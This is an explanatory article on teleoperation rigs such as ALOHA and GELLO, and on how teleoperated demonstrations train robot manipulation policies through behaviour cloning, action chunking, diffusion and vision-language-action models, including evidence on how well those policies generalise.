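# Teleoperation data for robot manipulation, and human control as a safety layer

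## What is teleoperation, and how much control does the person keep?

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot's movements from a distance in real time. The person moves a lever, a handle or a hand-held tracker, and the robot moves accordingly. Cameras show the person what happens at the robot's end, and on some machines motors push back against the person's hand. Sheridan (1989) described teleoperation as a way of extending human senses and hands through a communication link. The uses Sheridan listed include space, undersea work, nuclear power, surgery, mining and construction.

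Robotics laboratories now use the same equipment to teach robots. While a person steers a robot through a task, a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands. Each recording is called a demonstration. A program trained on many demonstrations, called a policy, learns to issue the commands itself. Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) that this method is attractive because the data come from the robot that will use them, so they match what that robot can do. The main drawback is that every hour of recording ties up a robot and a person.

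### Origins in nuclear work

Remote manipulation began as a way to handle radioactive material from behind a shielding wall. Raymond Goertz led research on the problem at Argonne National Laboratory in the late 1940s. One early Argonne machine gave the operator a separate switch for each motion. It could carry loads, but people worked it by trial and error, as Goertz recalled in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment*. A better design added a second arm on the operator's side of the wall and linked the two, so that the working arm copied the operator's. *Joining Teleoperation with Robotics for Advanced Manipulation in Hostile Environments* (Martin and Hamel, 1984) dates the first mechanical pair to 1948 and the first electric pair that returned force to the operator to 1954. Goertz applied for a patent on such a manipulator in 1949. Engineers called the two arms master and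 slave; many robotics papers now call them leader and follower.

Goertz reasoned that such an arm needs seven motions: three to place an object, three to turn it and one to grip. It also has to yield on contact, because manipulation is, in Goertz's description, "a series of collisions with motions and forces mixed in", and a rigid arm hits with its whole mass each time. The Argonne arms therefore used bilateral control, in which each arm moved the other, so the operator felt any push on the far arm. Military tests still found that work through the manipulator took about eight times as long as work by hand. Goertz thought the tests understated the difference, because the testers had picked jobs the machine could do. Martin and Hamel give the same ratio for a pair of force-reflecting arms, and a ratio of 60 to 80 for a joystick that returned no force.

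The person did the seeing and judging, so none of this needed a computer that understood the task. That is why remote control could work in a cluttered cell decades before any program could. Industrial robots, by contrast, were fast, stiff machines for orderly surroundings, where the same motion works every time. Robots could not cope with clutter on their own until there were cheap cameras and neural networks that turn images into joint commands. Recordings of people doing the job by remote control then became obvious training data for those networks.

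### An ALOHA station

ALOHA, which Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) described in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, made such recordings affordable for many laboratories. It implements Goertz's scheme with off-the-shelf parts. The operator moves two small leader arms by hand, and two larger follower arms copy them joint by joint.

The two followers are ViperX arms with six joints and a two-fingered gripper. Each costs about $5,600, reaches 75 centimetres and lifts 750 grams. The two leaders are WidowX arms from the same maker, at $3,300 each. The four arms cost $17,800 in total, and the rest of the budget of under $20,000 pays for four webcams, an aluminium frame and 3D-printed parts. Two of the webcams are mounted on the followers' wrists, and the other two are placed in front and above. Rubber bands carry part of the leaders' weight so that a person can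 operate them for more than half an hour.

Control and recording both run at 50 steps a second. At each step the station stores the leaders' joint angles, the followers' joint angles and a picture from each of the four cameras, so a minute of work produces 3,000 steps and 12,000 images. Zhao and colleagues treat the leaders' angles as the command because the followers' angles alone would not capture how much force was applied. When a gripper presses on something solid, the follower cannot reach the position set by the leader, and the gap between the two positions determines how hard the motors push. The operator has to judge this force by eye, because none of it is passed back to the leaders.

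The person can also compensate for cheap hardware by eye. The ViperX is accurate only to 5 to 8 millimetres, while an error of a few millimetres ruins the tasks the station was built for. People still used it to thread zip ties and push memory modules into a motherboard, because they could see each miss and correct it. ACT, a learning method published with the station, trains policies on recordings from the station. Google DeepMind later helped develop a sturdier version, and the paper on it, *ALOHA 2* (2024), shows a fleet that can collect thousands of demonstrations a day. *U-ARM* (2025) lists an ALOHA at $24,000, more than the original budget.

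### Other interfaces, and what they lose

Most of ALOHA's cost is its robot arms, two of which serve only as handles for the operator. *GELLO* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2023) replaces these two with half-size, 3D-printed copies of whichever arm the laboratory owns. Each copy has the same joints in the same order as the real arm, so its joint angles can be sent directly to the robot.

Virtual-reality (VR) controllers instead track the hand's position and orientation, and software calculates joint angles that bring the gripper to the same pose. One controller can therefore drive many kinds of robot, but the operator no longer feels where the arm runs out of reach. The calculation also breaks down near singularities, poses in which the arm cannot move in some direction however its joints turn. A 3D mouse, a knob that the user pushes and twists, is even less direct because it sets the gripper's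 speed rather than its position.

| Device | Approximate price | Command it records | Force returned to the hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3D mouse | $150 | Speed of the gripper | None |
| VR headset and controllers | $300 | Pose of the hand | None; vibration can signal events |
| GELLO | $300 | Joint angles | None from the robot; the copy's own joint limits |
| ALOHA, whole station | Under $20,000 | Joint angles | None from the robot; the leader's own weight |
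| Second industrial arm as leader | $30,000 | Joint angles | Possible, with bilateral control |
| Desktop haptic device | $40,000 | Pose of the hand | Yes |

Wu and colleagues, who supply most of these prices, also had twelve volunteers try three of the devices on five tasks at a station with two robot arms, after five minutes of practice on each device. The volunteers succeeded in 92 percent of attempts with GELLO, 72 percent with VR controllers and 63 percent with 3D mice. VR did as well as GELLO on the easiest task, hanging up a hat with one arm, but fell behind on tasks such as plugging in a USB cable, where it succeeded in half of attempts. The group was small and the researchers had designed GELLO themselves, but the results fit the mechanics, since copying joints helps most when the arm works near its limits. No device is best for every task. *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation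 Interfaces* (2026) found the VR controller better for pushing a button and the 3D mouse better for turning a knob.

Touch is the sense that operators most often lose. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) distinguish force feedback, which resists the operator's hand as the object resists the robot, from tactile feedback, which signals contact at the fingertips through vibration or pressure. Low-cost rigs usually have neither, though that is changing. *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025) adds force feedback to GELLO. In *Pixel*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a wheeled humanoid for under $15,000 whose motorised leader arms pass the robot's contact forces back to the operator.

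Two older interfaces, surgical consoles and excavator joysticks, produce recordings as a by-product of paid work. At a surgical console, the surgeon moves a pair of handles while watching video from a camera inside the body, and thin instruments repeat the movements at a smaller scale. The system can log both the motion and the video. Earlier generations of the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, returned little or no force to the surgeon's hands, so Wu and colleagues are too generous when they count robot surgery among the fields whose devices return force. Excavator joysticks typically command how fast the boom or bucket moves, so a log of stick positions is of little use unless it also includes the machine's posture. An operator who moves from the cab to a distant desk also no longer feels the seat tilt and vibrate.

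The surest way to restore touch is to remove the distance between the person and the robot. *Flash ALOHA* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by fixing handles to the working arms, so that the person guides the robot directly. Seven volunteers with little or no experience inserted a battery up to three times as fast this way as on an ALOHA 2. Ye and colleagues classify hand-guiding as teleoperation, although the person must be within reach of the robot. Handheld grippers go further and record a person's movements with no robot present.

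### From full control to a right to override

How much of the work the person does is separate from which device they use. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remotely driven ground vehicles, describes a continuum from direct control to supervised autonomy, with real systems blending the modes. The same is true of robot arms. Loading a dishwasher is a good example of the steps along this continuum. The task takes reach as well as dexterity, and *Mobile ALOHA* (2024), which put an ALOHA on wheels for under $32,000, lists dishwashers among the places its fixed-height arms struggle to reach.

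Under direct control, the operator directs every movement. The robot picks up a plate when the operator closes their hand, and slides it between the prongs as the operator steers. If the operator lets go of the controls, the work stops. The operator remains in charge even with an added safeguard, such as software that refuses any command that would drive the arm into the open door.

In shared control, the operator and the robot both contribute to the same movement. The operator brings the plate towards the rack, and the robot infers which slot the operator means, straightens the plate and limits the grip. This makes long sessions less tiring, but the recorded movements are no longer purely the operator's, so Ye and colleagues want dataset builders to report how much the software helped.

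In remote assistance, the robot controls its own movements. It loads the plates by itself until it reaches something it cannot place, perhaps a wooden bowl, then sends a picture and a question to a person elsewhere. The person answers "leave it on the counter" or marks a spot to grasp, and the robot decides how to move. One person can help several robots as long as their questions do not arrive at the same time.

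In supervisory control, the person sets the goal (glasses on top, pans below, nothing wooden), watches the robot carry it out, and changes the plan or takes over when something goes wrong. The robot closes the control loop, meaning it compares its sensor readings with the goal and corrects its own movements many times a second. William Ferrell and Sheridan proposed this arrangement in 1967 for machines in deep space, where signal delay rules out steering by hand because the operator would have to wait for a picture after every small movement. *Superman*, Brooks and Sheridan's late-1970s report on an undersea manipulator, models the relationship on a human boss and subordinate. The supervisor plans, teaches, monitors and corrects, and has to trust the subordinate to do as directed.

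Brooks and Sheridan compared manual control with computer-assisted control on jobs such as fetching a tool, removing a nut, opening a valve and digging. Even with a clear view and no delay, computer help improved on every form of manual control except the leader-follower arm with force feedback, which was good enough that a person gained nothing from handing work to the computer. In those conditions, supervision was useful because the other manual controls were poor. The argument for it today depends more on labour, since direct control occupies one person for every robot.

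The last step is autonomy with a right to override. For example, a robot loads the dishwasher while nobody watches, and anyone in the household may stop it or take control. The person formally keeps the final say, but this is useful only if somebody notices a problem, such as a cracked glass in the gripper or a toddler at the open door, and can reach the controls in time.

### One link, two uses

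A person can use the link that carries commands to a robot both to give demonstrations for training a policy and to take over while the policy is running. A computer can record these interventions as further training data. If a person takes over when the robot is about to drop a plate, the policy can learn from the correction what to do in a situation that its original demonstrations may not have included.

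Collecting data and stepping in require different equipment, though, so a rig that is excellent for demonstrations can still be a poor emergency control. An operator collecting data can sit beside the robot, work slowly and throw away failed attempts. Tao and colleagues designed their VR interface for this use, and the operator looks straight at the robot, with no video link. An operator who has to step in may be in another city with several robots to watch, and must succeed on the first attempt. Leader-follower rigs have a further problem, which Brooks and Sheridan met in their laboratory. While the computer moves the follower arm, the operator's leader arm stays where it was, so the two no longer match at the moment of takeover, and someone or something must line them up before the operator has proper control.

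Two questions follow. The first is how much recordings of human operators have helped robots handle tasks, objects and rooms that nobody demonstrated, and whether cheaper kinds of data could do as well. The second is whether a remote operator can still protect people once the robot does most of the work alone. Sheridan, quoted in the *Superman* report, said that engineers automate the predictable part of the work and "hope the human supervisor will take care of" the rest.

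## How does a recorded demonstration become a policy?

On an ALOHA station, a trained policy replaces the leader arms. The policy is a neural network that reads the cameras and joint sensors and outputs the next joint angles. Most manipulation policies start from behaviour cloning, which means training the network to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation.

### From recording to running robot

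Zhao and colleagues tested ACT on six real tasks, including pushing a battery into a remote control. For most tasks, an operator recorded 50 demonstrations, each lasting 8 to 14 seconds, or 400 to 700 steps. This gave only 10 to 20 minutes of data per task, which took 30 to 60 minutes to collect because the operator made mistakes and had to reset the scene between attempts.

The recording software has to line up the data streams in time because, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Physical AI*, cameras and joint sensors run at different rates and with different delays. If the camera images lagged by a tenth of a second, a station running at 50 steps a second would pair each command with a view five steps old. Someone then throws out the bad recordings. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation data ends up being useful for training.

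Each remaining time step becomes a training example. The input is four pictures and 14 joint positions, seven for each arm including its gripper. The correct answer is the command the person gave. The network predicts that command, the computer measures the error, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it. The ACT network has about 80 million parameters, and Zhao and colleagues trained a new one for each task in about five hours on a single graphics card.

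When the robot runs on its own, the network takes in live pictures and joint positions and returns target angles in about a hundredth of a second. Controllers inside the motors then drive the joints to those angles. The battery policy succeeded in 96 percent of 25 trials. Threading a velcro cable tie through a 3-millimetre loop in mid-air was harder. The policy succeeded 20 percent of the time, even with twice as many demonstrations. The black tie was hard to see against the black table.

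### The behaviour cloning objective

Behaviour cloning looks for the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

N is the number of recorded time steps, about 25,000 for 50 demonstrations of 500 steps, and i is the index of a step. The observation oᵢ contains the pictures and joint positions at step i, and aᵢ is the command the person gave at that step. π is the policy, so π(oᵢ; θ) is the command the network would give with its current parameters θ. The loss ℓ measures the gap between the two commands, for example as the squared difference between their joint angles, and Σ adds up the losses over all steps.

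Many policies output a probability for every possible command instead of a single command. The loss is then −log π(aᵢ | oᵢ; θ), which is small when the policy assigns a high probability to the command the person gave.

The formula does not measure whether the battery went in. Every oᵢ also comes from a moment when a person was in control. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that cloning minimises the loss in the states the demonstrator reached, but a robot needs a small loss in the states its own policy reaches.

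The loss is therefore an unreliable guide to how well the robot will do. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies in simulation on scripted demonstrations designed to resemble human ones. Success generally held steady or kept rising after the loss on held-out demonstrations started to worsen, which is the usual signal to stop training in most of machine learning. In one comparison, policies trained on 10,000 demonstrations did slightly better than policies trained on 50,000 from the same source. Park and Levine have no definitive explanation for this. In practice, a team has to run the robot to find out how well a policy works.

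### Why small errors compound

If the gripper picks up the battery a few millimetres off centre, the battery sits at an angle that no demonstrator produced, so the next picture is unlike anything in the training data. The network's next command is then less reliable and may tilt the battery further, a process called compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get:

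J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps in the task, J(π) is the policy's expected total cost over those steps, and J(π*) is the demonstrator's. ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. The bound assumes that no single step costs more than 1. It does not assume that the policy can recover from a mistake, so one mistake may make every later step costly. T is squared because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and up to T costly steps can follow it.

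In a 10-second task with 500 steps, a policy that matches the demonstrator 99.9 percent of the time has about a 61 percent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finishing without an error, if errors are independent. With T = 500 and ε = 0.001, the bound on extra cost is 250, half of the worst possible total. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected cost would be 0.5.

Some problems do reach the bound, but only when the errors come early. For example, an average error of 0.001 over 500 steps could mean a 50 percent chance of going wrong on the first step and no errors after that. Half of the runs would then lose all 500 steps, for an average loss of 250. If the errors were spread evenly and every step after the first error were lost, the average loss would be about 107 steps.

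Real policies often do much better than this because most mistakes are recoverable. A gripper that is a millimetre too far left is usually still within the range of positions that people recorded, and the next picture shows the offset. Ross and colleagues also proved that if one wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the demonstrator takes over afterwards, the policy's extra cost is at most uTε. In the example above, u = 5 gives a bound of 2.5. But ε must now be the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, which ordinary demonstrations do not cover. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, has an expert supply the right action in those states.

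Later theoretical results are mixed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, with the −log loss, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's need grow only in proportion to the task length T. This result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, and a network that can represent that behaviour exactly. For a simulated walking robot, the gap did not grow with task length once they had scaled the rewards to be comparable.

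Errors are harder to avoid when a policy outputs joint angles than when it chooses among a few buttons, because a network almost never reproduces an angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the errors of a smooth policy with no randomness can grow exponentially with T, even when the physical system naturally damps disturbances. The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations, but the correction that stabilizes one destabilizes the other. This is a worst case, but simple cloning does fail badly in practice. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) reports average success rates between 0.5 and 9.8 percent over 51 manipulation tasks for six methods that predict one action at a time.

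### Action chunking

ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) uses a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. At each decision, the network predicts the next k commands instead of one. In the simplest version, the robot carries out all k before it observes its surroundings again. With k = 100, a 500-step task needs only five decisions, so there are far fewer chances to drift. In simulation, Zhao and colleagues raised average success from 1 percent at k = 1 to 44 percent at k = 100. Even longer chunks did slightly worse because the robot went too long without new observations.

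Switching abruptly from one chunk to the next makes the arm jerk. To avoid this, the full version of ACT predicts a new chunk at every step and takes a weighted average of all its predictions for the current step. This raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about why chunking helps so much. Zhao and colleagues gave compounding error as the main reason but also mentioned pauses. An operator may wait half a second before closing the gripper, and the image looks the same at the start and end of the wait. A policy that receives only the current image cannot determine how long it has been waiting, so it may wait forever. A chunk can contain the whole pause and the grasp that follows.

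Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, think this second reason matters more. They compared human demonstrations with ones from automated demonstrators whose every action depended only on what the policy could see. Policies trained on the automated data did best when they looked again after every action, on all four simulated tasks. On one task, the researchers then gave the automated demonstrator some human habits, such as waiting for a hidden number of steps or lining up repeatedly before an insertion, and policies again did better with longer stretches between looks. Compounding error had a large effect only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations.

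Other evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. Park and Levine found that policies predicting one action at a time failed almost completely even with an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations, so a shortage of data cannot be the only cause. When they removed the hidden plans from their demonstrations, the advantage of chunking shrank but did not disappear. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, 2026) matched the performance of chunking with policies that choose each action from an older observation, even though these policies still decide at every step.

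An alternative to chunking is to give the policy a memory of past frames. With 1,000 demonstrations, Zeng and colleagues got 93.2 percent success from policies that saw 12 to 20 past frames and took a new observation after at most a few actions, compared with 90.6 percent for the best policy with two frames. But Park and Levine found that adding history made their policies fit the data better and perform worse. This may be because the network learns to repeat its previous action, which is nearly always a good guess in a recording. Whether memory can replace chunking is still unsettled.

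### Averaging, and how diffusion and flow matching avoid it

Suppose half of the demonstrations steer the gripper 10 centimetres to the left of a vase and the other half steer it 10 centimetres to the right. Both routes avoid the vase, but a network trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the two commands, which no demonstrator gave and which sends the gripper straight into the vase.

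ACT handles such variation with an extra input called a style variable. During training, a second network compresses each recorded chunk into this variable, which gives the policy some information about how the person did the task that time. At run time, the variable is set to zero, its average value. Without the style variable, success on human demonstrations fell from 35.3 to 2 percent, while success on scripted demonstrations hardly changed.

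Diffusion policies, which use the same technique as many image generators, start from a chunk of random numbers and refine it in several steps into a plausible chunk of commands. Different random numbers can lead to the left-hand or right-hand path, and few lead to the middle.

Flow matching is a closely related method with a simple training rule. Training mixes a recorded chunk a with a random chunk z to get x = (1 − τ)z + τa, where τ is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives x, τ and the robot's observation, and learns to predict a − z, the direction from noise to the recorded commands. At run time, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction. Chunking is still useful because a policy that draws a new sample at every step might start to the left and then switch direction. Zeng and colleagues saw simulated robots switch back and forth between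 two good options until time ran out.

The standard explanation for the success of diffusion and similar methods is that they can learn from demonstrators who do the same task in different ways, but this may not be the main reason. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) analyzed the components of such policies on 28 benchmarks and dispute several popular explanations. They attribute most of the success to the combination of adding noise during training and computing the action in several steps. Simchowitz and colleagues likewise found that diffusion reduces compounding error even when the demonstrator has only one way of doing the task.

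### Vision-language-action and world-action models

An ACT policy trained from scratch learns only from its demonstrations. If they all show the same red cup, nothing in its training links the word "cup" to a blue one. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network already trained on images and text from the web, and is then trained on robot recordings to output actions.

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, took a camera picture and a question about what the robot should do, and output a string of whole numbers encoding the gripper's position, rotation and opening. When asked to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, the robot grabbed the can and moved it towards a photograph of the singer, who appeared nowhere in the robot data. The model learned how to move an arm from the robot data rather than from web data. To collect the robot data,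 Google had people teleoperate 13 robots over 17 months and record more than 130,000 demonstrations.

Even the smallest version of RT-2 produced only about five actions a second, and its use of whole numbers limited its precision. Physical Intelligence, a company that several members of the RT-2 team helped to found, combined the VLA with the methods above. Its models use flow matching to generate up to 50 actions at once, with decimal values. Most large developers have since adopted similar designs. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model (2025) also breaks an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen" into smaller steps, and π0.7 (2026) generates pictures of what the cameras should see once the next step is complete.

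Text and still images contain little about how objects move when pushed. World-action models are meant to supply this information by starting from a video model. Nvidia's DreamZero (2026) learned from several hundred hours of video of teleoperated robots, together with the commands, and predicts both the next frame and the next action. Jim Fan of Nvidia expects such models to replace VLAs. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, sees the two as similar ideas working at different levels of abstraction. Both men have a stake in the answer. π0.7, a VLA that generates images of future states, already makes the distinction less clear. Both kinds of model learn their actions largely from teleoperated recordings, so faults in the recordings affect both.

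### What makes a demonstration good or bad

The cloning loss treats every recorded command as correct, including hesitations. Pauses are especially hard to correct. Zeng and colleagues ran three rounds in which the demonstrator took over from a failing policy, adding 40 corrections each round. The policy missed fewer insertions but still got stuck repeatedly while lining up the part, because the corrections contained the same hidden pauses as the original data.

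Demonstrations also vary, even when one person records them all. In a task where one gripper hands a piece of tape to the other in mid-air, Zhao and colleagues' operator made the handover in a different place each time. In a simulated task of passing a cube between grippers, ACT succeeded in 86 percent of attempts after training on scripted demonstrations and 50 percent after training on human ones. Using several operators adds more variation because they differ in skill, speed and where they grasp, and a plain recording doesn't identify which habit it shows.

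Some flaws in demonstrations come from the equipment. Zhao and colleagues had six people thread a zip tie with the ALOHA arms, which took 20 seconds on average at 50 commands a second and 33 seconds at 5. According to an opinion piece in The Robot Report, a trade publication, operators who cannot feel contact or judge depth move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns to do the same. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it follows from cloning, which trains the policy to copy the operator's actions.

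Missing force signals cause another problem. Gao and colleagues note that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact state uncertain. ALOHA's recorded commands capture only indirectly how hard the operator pressed, and its policies receive no force readings. A rig that lets the operator feel contact should produce better demonstrations, but if the rig doesn't record the forces, the operator is reacting to information that the policy never receives.

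Filtering often creates the most serious gap in the training data. If every recording shows a clean success, the policy has no examples of what to do after a failure. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a test of how policies recover, describes a robot that missed a bowl and carried on towards the plate with an empty gripper. At a 2026 robotics contest, soft parcels sometimes stopped halfway through a flip. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) traces many failures to such half-finished states, which the demonstrations rarely contained.

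Consistent demonstrations are easier to imitate, but they cover a narrow range of states. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning limits compounding error when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. One way to widen the range is to add small random disturbances while the expert is acting, so that the recording includes the expert's corrections. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee for this method. Zhao and colleagues rejected it for fine manipulation because a random nudge can ruin an attempt to thread a cable tie. For such tasks, people have to record recoveries on purpose or take over when the policy gets stuck.

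## How general are policies trained on teleoperated demonstrations?

An operator can record how to recover from a badly gripped battery, but nobody can record every object, room and chore that a robot will meet. Robotics papers call a policy "general" when it handles situations missing from its demonstrations, but the word covers at least four different abilities.

A policy can generalize well in one way and fail at another. One that has learned to put a red cup in one dishwasher might still succeed when the cup stands 10 centimetres further left (new positions), or when it is given a blue mug or a dishwasher in another kitchen (new objects and rooms). It might do a chore that nobody demonstrated, such as taking the clean cups out (new tasks), or do the original chore with a different robot's arms (new bodies).

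Many published scores are measured after the policy has been post-trained on 50 to 130 demonstrations of the test task. In these cases, a high score often shows little beyond the policy's ability to handle new positions.

### From one robot to 50,000 hours

Google used the same demonstrations, all from a single type of robot, to train RT-1 (2022) and later RT-2. Open X-Embodiment (2023) instead pooled recordings from many laboratories. It holds over a million recordings from 22 robot bodies, according to *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Allshire, Singh and colleagues, in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, say the dataset's uneven quality and noisy labels make it hard to use. They consider DROID (2024) high-quality, but it mostly shows one arm picking something up and putting it down. AgiBot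 World has 3,000 hours of two-armed work, on a robot that costs $30,000.

Companies built larger training sets by adding private data. Physical Intelligence trained π0 (2024) on Open X-Embodiment and its own recordings from eight kinds of robot, more than 10,000 hours in all. The largest open teleoperation dataset is now ABC-130K, which Allshire and colleagues recorded on an inexpensive two-armed robot. It has 134,806 recordings of 195 tasks, totaling 3,553 hours. The tasks include folding paper planes and pulling credit cards out of wallets.

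The Chinese company Robbyant used about 20,000 hours of teleoperated data for LingBot-VLA in January 2026 and 50,000 hours of robot data for its successor in July. *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team filtered about 90,000 hours down to those 50,000. Software removed jerky recordings and ones in which the robot hardly moved. Human checkers removed videos that were blurred or didn't match the logged joint positions.

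### Why a new room is worth more than another demonstration

Total hours are a poor measure of a dataset if most of the recordings show the same table. Lin and colleagues tested this with more than 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on a real robot. They collected the demonstrations with handheld grippers rather than teleoperation, because a person can easily carry a gripper from room to room. They trained single-task diffusion policies by ordinary behaviour cloning.

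They studied two tasks in depth. In one, the robot pours water from a bottle into a mug and sets the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it puts a computer mouse on a mat, facing forwards. For each task they recorded 32 objects in one room, one object in 32 rooms, and 32 rooms with a different object in each. They made 120 demonstrations per object, room or pair. They trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects, rooms or pairs, using anywhere from all the demonstrations down to one in 32. Every test used objects or rooms that were absent from the training data. Testers gave each step of the task up to three points and ran the policies in random order to limit their bias.

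If S is the score as a fraction of the maximum, then 1 − S is the gap that remains. With all the demonstrations in use, the gap shrank roughly as a power law:

1 − S ≈ β X^(−α)

X is the number of objects, rooms or room-object pairs in training. The fitted curves were as follows.

| What varied in training | Gap when pouring water | Gap when placing the mouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects, in one room | 0.825 X^(−0.703) | 0.826 X^(−0.697) |
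| Rooms, with one object | 1.180 X^(−0.844) | 0.827 X^(−0.466) |
| Rooms and objects together | 1.068 X^(−0.579) | 1.263 X^(−0.683) |

Doubling X therefore removes between 28 and 44 percent of the remaining gap, depending on the row. Each curve has only six points, too few to estimate whether the gap stops shrinking somewhere above zero. The formula fails at the low end, where it gives a gap of more than 1 for a single room-object pair, which is worse than total failure. Lin and colleagues also extend it upwards to predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs, but they haven't checked this.

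Repeating demonstrations helped much less. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. The likely reason is that the network can use anything constant in a room, such as a white table or a lamp on the left, to decide where to reach. Correcting this requires demonstrations from a different room. When rooms were scarce, extra objects in the same room were a partial substitute. Going from one bottle to four raised the pouring score from 0.14 to 0.36 with one room, but made no difference with 16 rooms (0.74 and 0.73).

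Lin and colleagues recommend collecting 50 demonstrations in each of many rooms, using one object per room. They tested this approach on two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in an afternoon. Across all four tasks, the policies succeeded in 85 to 92.5 percent of trials in eight new rooms with new objects.

This is strong evidence for one kind of generality. The policies handled new objects and rooms, but only for short tasks and familiar types of objects, and each policy could do only one task. Their performance also depended partly on pretraining the network's vision component on images unrelated to robots. Training that component from scratch instead reduced the pouring score from 0.90 to 0.03.

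Physical Intelligence found a similar pattern in homes. Its π0.5 model (2025) could tidy kitchens and bedrooms that weren't in its training data. When trained on data from about 100 locations, it performed nearly as well as a version trained on data from the test homes.

### New tasks and new bodies

π0.7 is the most ambitious attempt so far at the other two kinds of generality. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained this five-billion-parameter model on far more than good demonstrations. They added failed attempts, runs by earlier policies, human interventions, first-person video of people's hands and material from the web.

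Because cloning copies failures as readily as successes, the training data is labelled with how long the attempt took, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment. When the robot runs, the model is prompted for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. Leaving out either the labels or the runs by earlier policies made the model worse at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. With both, the single model roughly matched π*0.6 policies specialised for each of those jobs through reinforcement learning.

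Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had never seen, with sequences of three to six instructions. It did clearly better than π0.5 and π0.6, and it also handled indirect requests better, such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup". In a harder test, the researchers asked for food to be moved from the microwave to the fridge, when every relevant recording showed the reverse. Earlier models tended to repeat the recorded task regardless of the instruction, while π0.7 followed the instruction much more often.

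The evidence is more tentative for new tasks. Physical Intelligence had its robot use kitchen appliances without collecting demonstrations of those tasks, and describes the results as "early signs" of combining skills in new ways. In one case, the robot loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person told it what to do at each step. Researchers can then use these instructions to train a higher-level policy that gives the steps in the person's place. Someone still has to teach the robot the new task, but can do so by talking instead of teleoperating it.

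Ai and colleagues concede that, with training data this broad, they generally can't measure how novel a test instruction is. A model trained on opening hundreds of drawers has already learned much of what using an air fryer requires. To keep their generalisation tests fair, the researchers didn't train on any runs recorded during those tests.

In the best-known result, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, although its training data contained no folding on those arms. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* gives the success rate as 80 percent. According to Ai and colleagues, this matched expert operators who were trying to fold with those arms for the first time. The robot had to fold in a different way rather than replay old movements, because the UR5e arms are longer and much heavier than the arms in most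 of the data, stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, and have grippers of a different shape.

Still, only the combination of robot and task was new to π0.7. Other robots in the data had folded laundry, and the company's recordings for π0 already included pairs of UR5e arms doing other work. The result suggests that people who own several kinds of robot may not have to record every task on each one. It doesn't show that a policy can control a robot that is entirely absent from its training data.

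### Do more hours keep helping?

The largest published comparison uses LingBot-VLA. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) increased the model's pretraining from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of teleoperation on nine two-armed robots and measured success on 25 real tasks. Success rose throughout, with no sign of levelling off. All the models also received demonstrations of the test tasks before the test, so the results show that more pretraining gives a better starting point for learning those tasks. The comparison probably can't separate the effect of more hours from the effect of more variety, since a larger sample of recordings tends to contain more kinds of task.

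The starting point does save demonstrations. On eight tasks, LingBot-VLA did better with 80 demonstrations per task than π0.5 did with 130.

The gain from 20,000 to 60,000 hours was smaller. Wu, Wang and colleagues compared LingBot-VLA with its successor on nine tasks and two robots. The successor's training data also included 10,000 hours of first-person human video. On one robot, average success rose from 30.0 to 34.4 percent. The scores move in steps of ten points, which suggests ten trials per task, so the difference is about four successes in 90 trials. On the other robot, the average stayed at 15.6 percent, though success at taking a bowl out of a microwave fell from 100 to 30 percent. The newer model also has a different design, so even the small gain on the first robot may not come from the extra hours.

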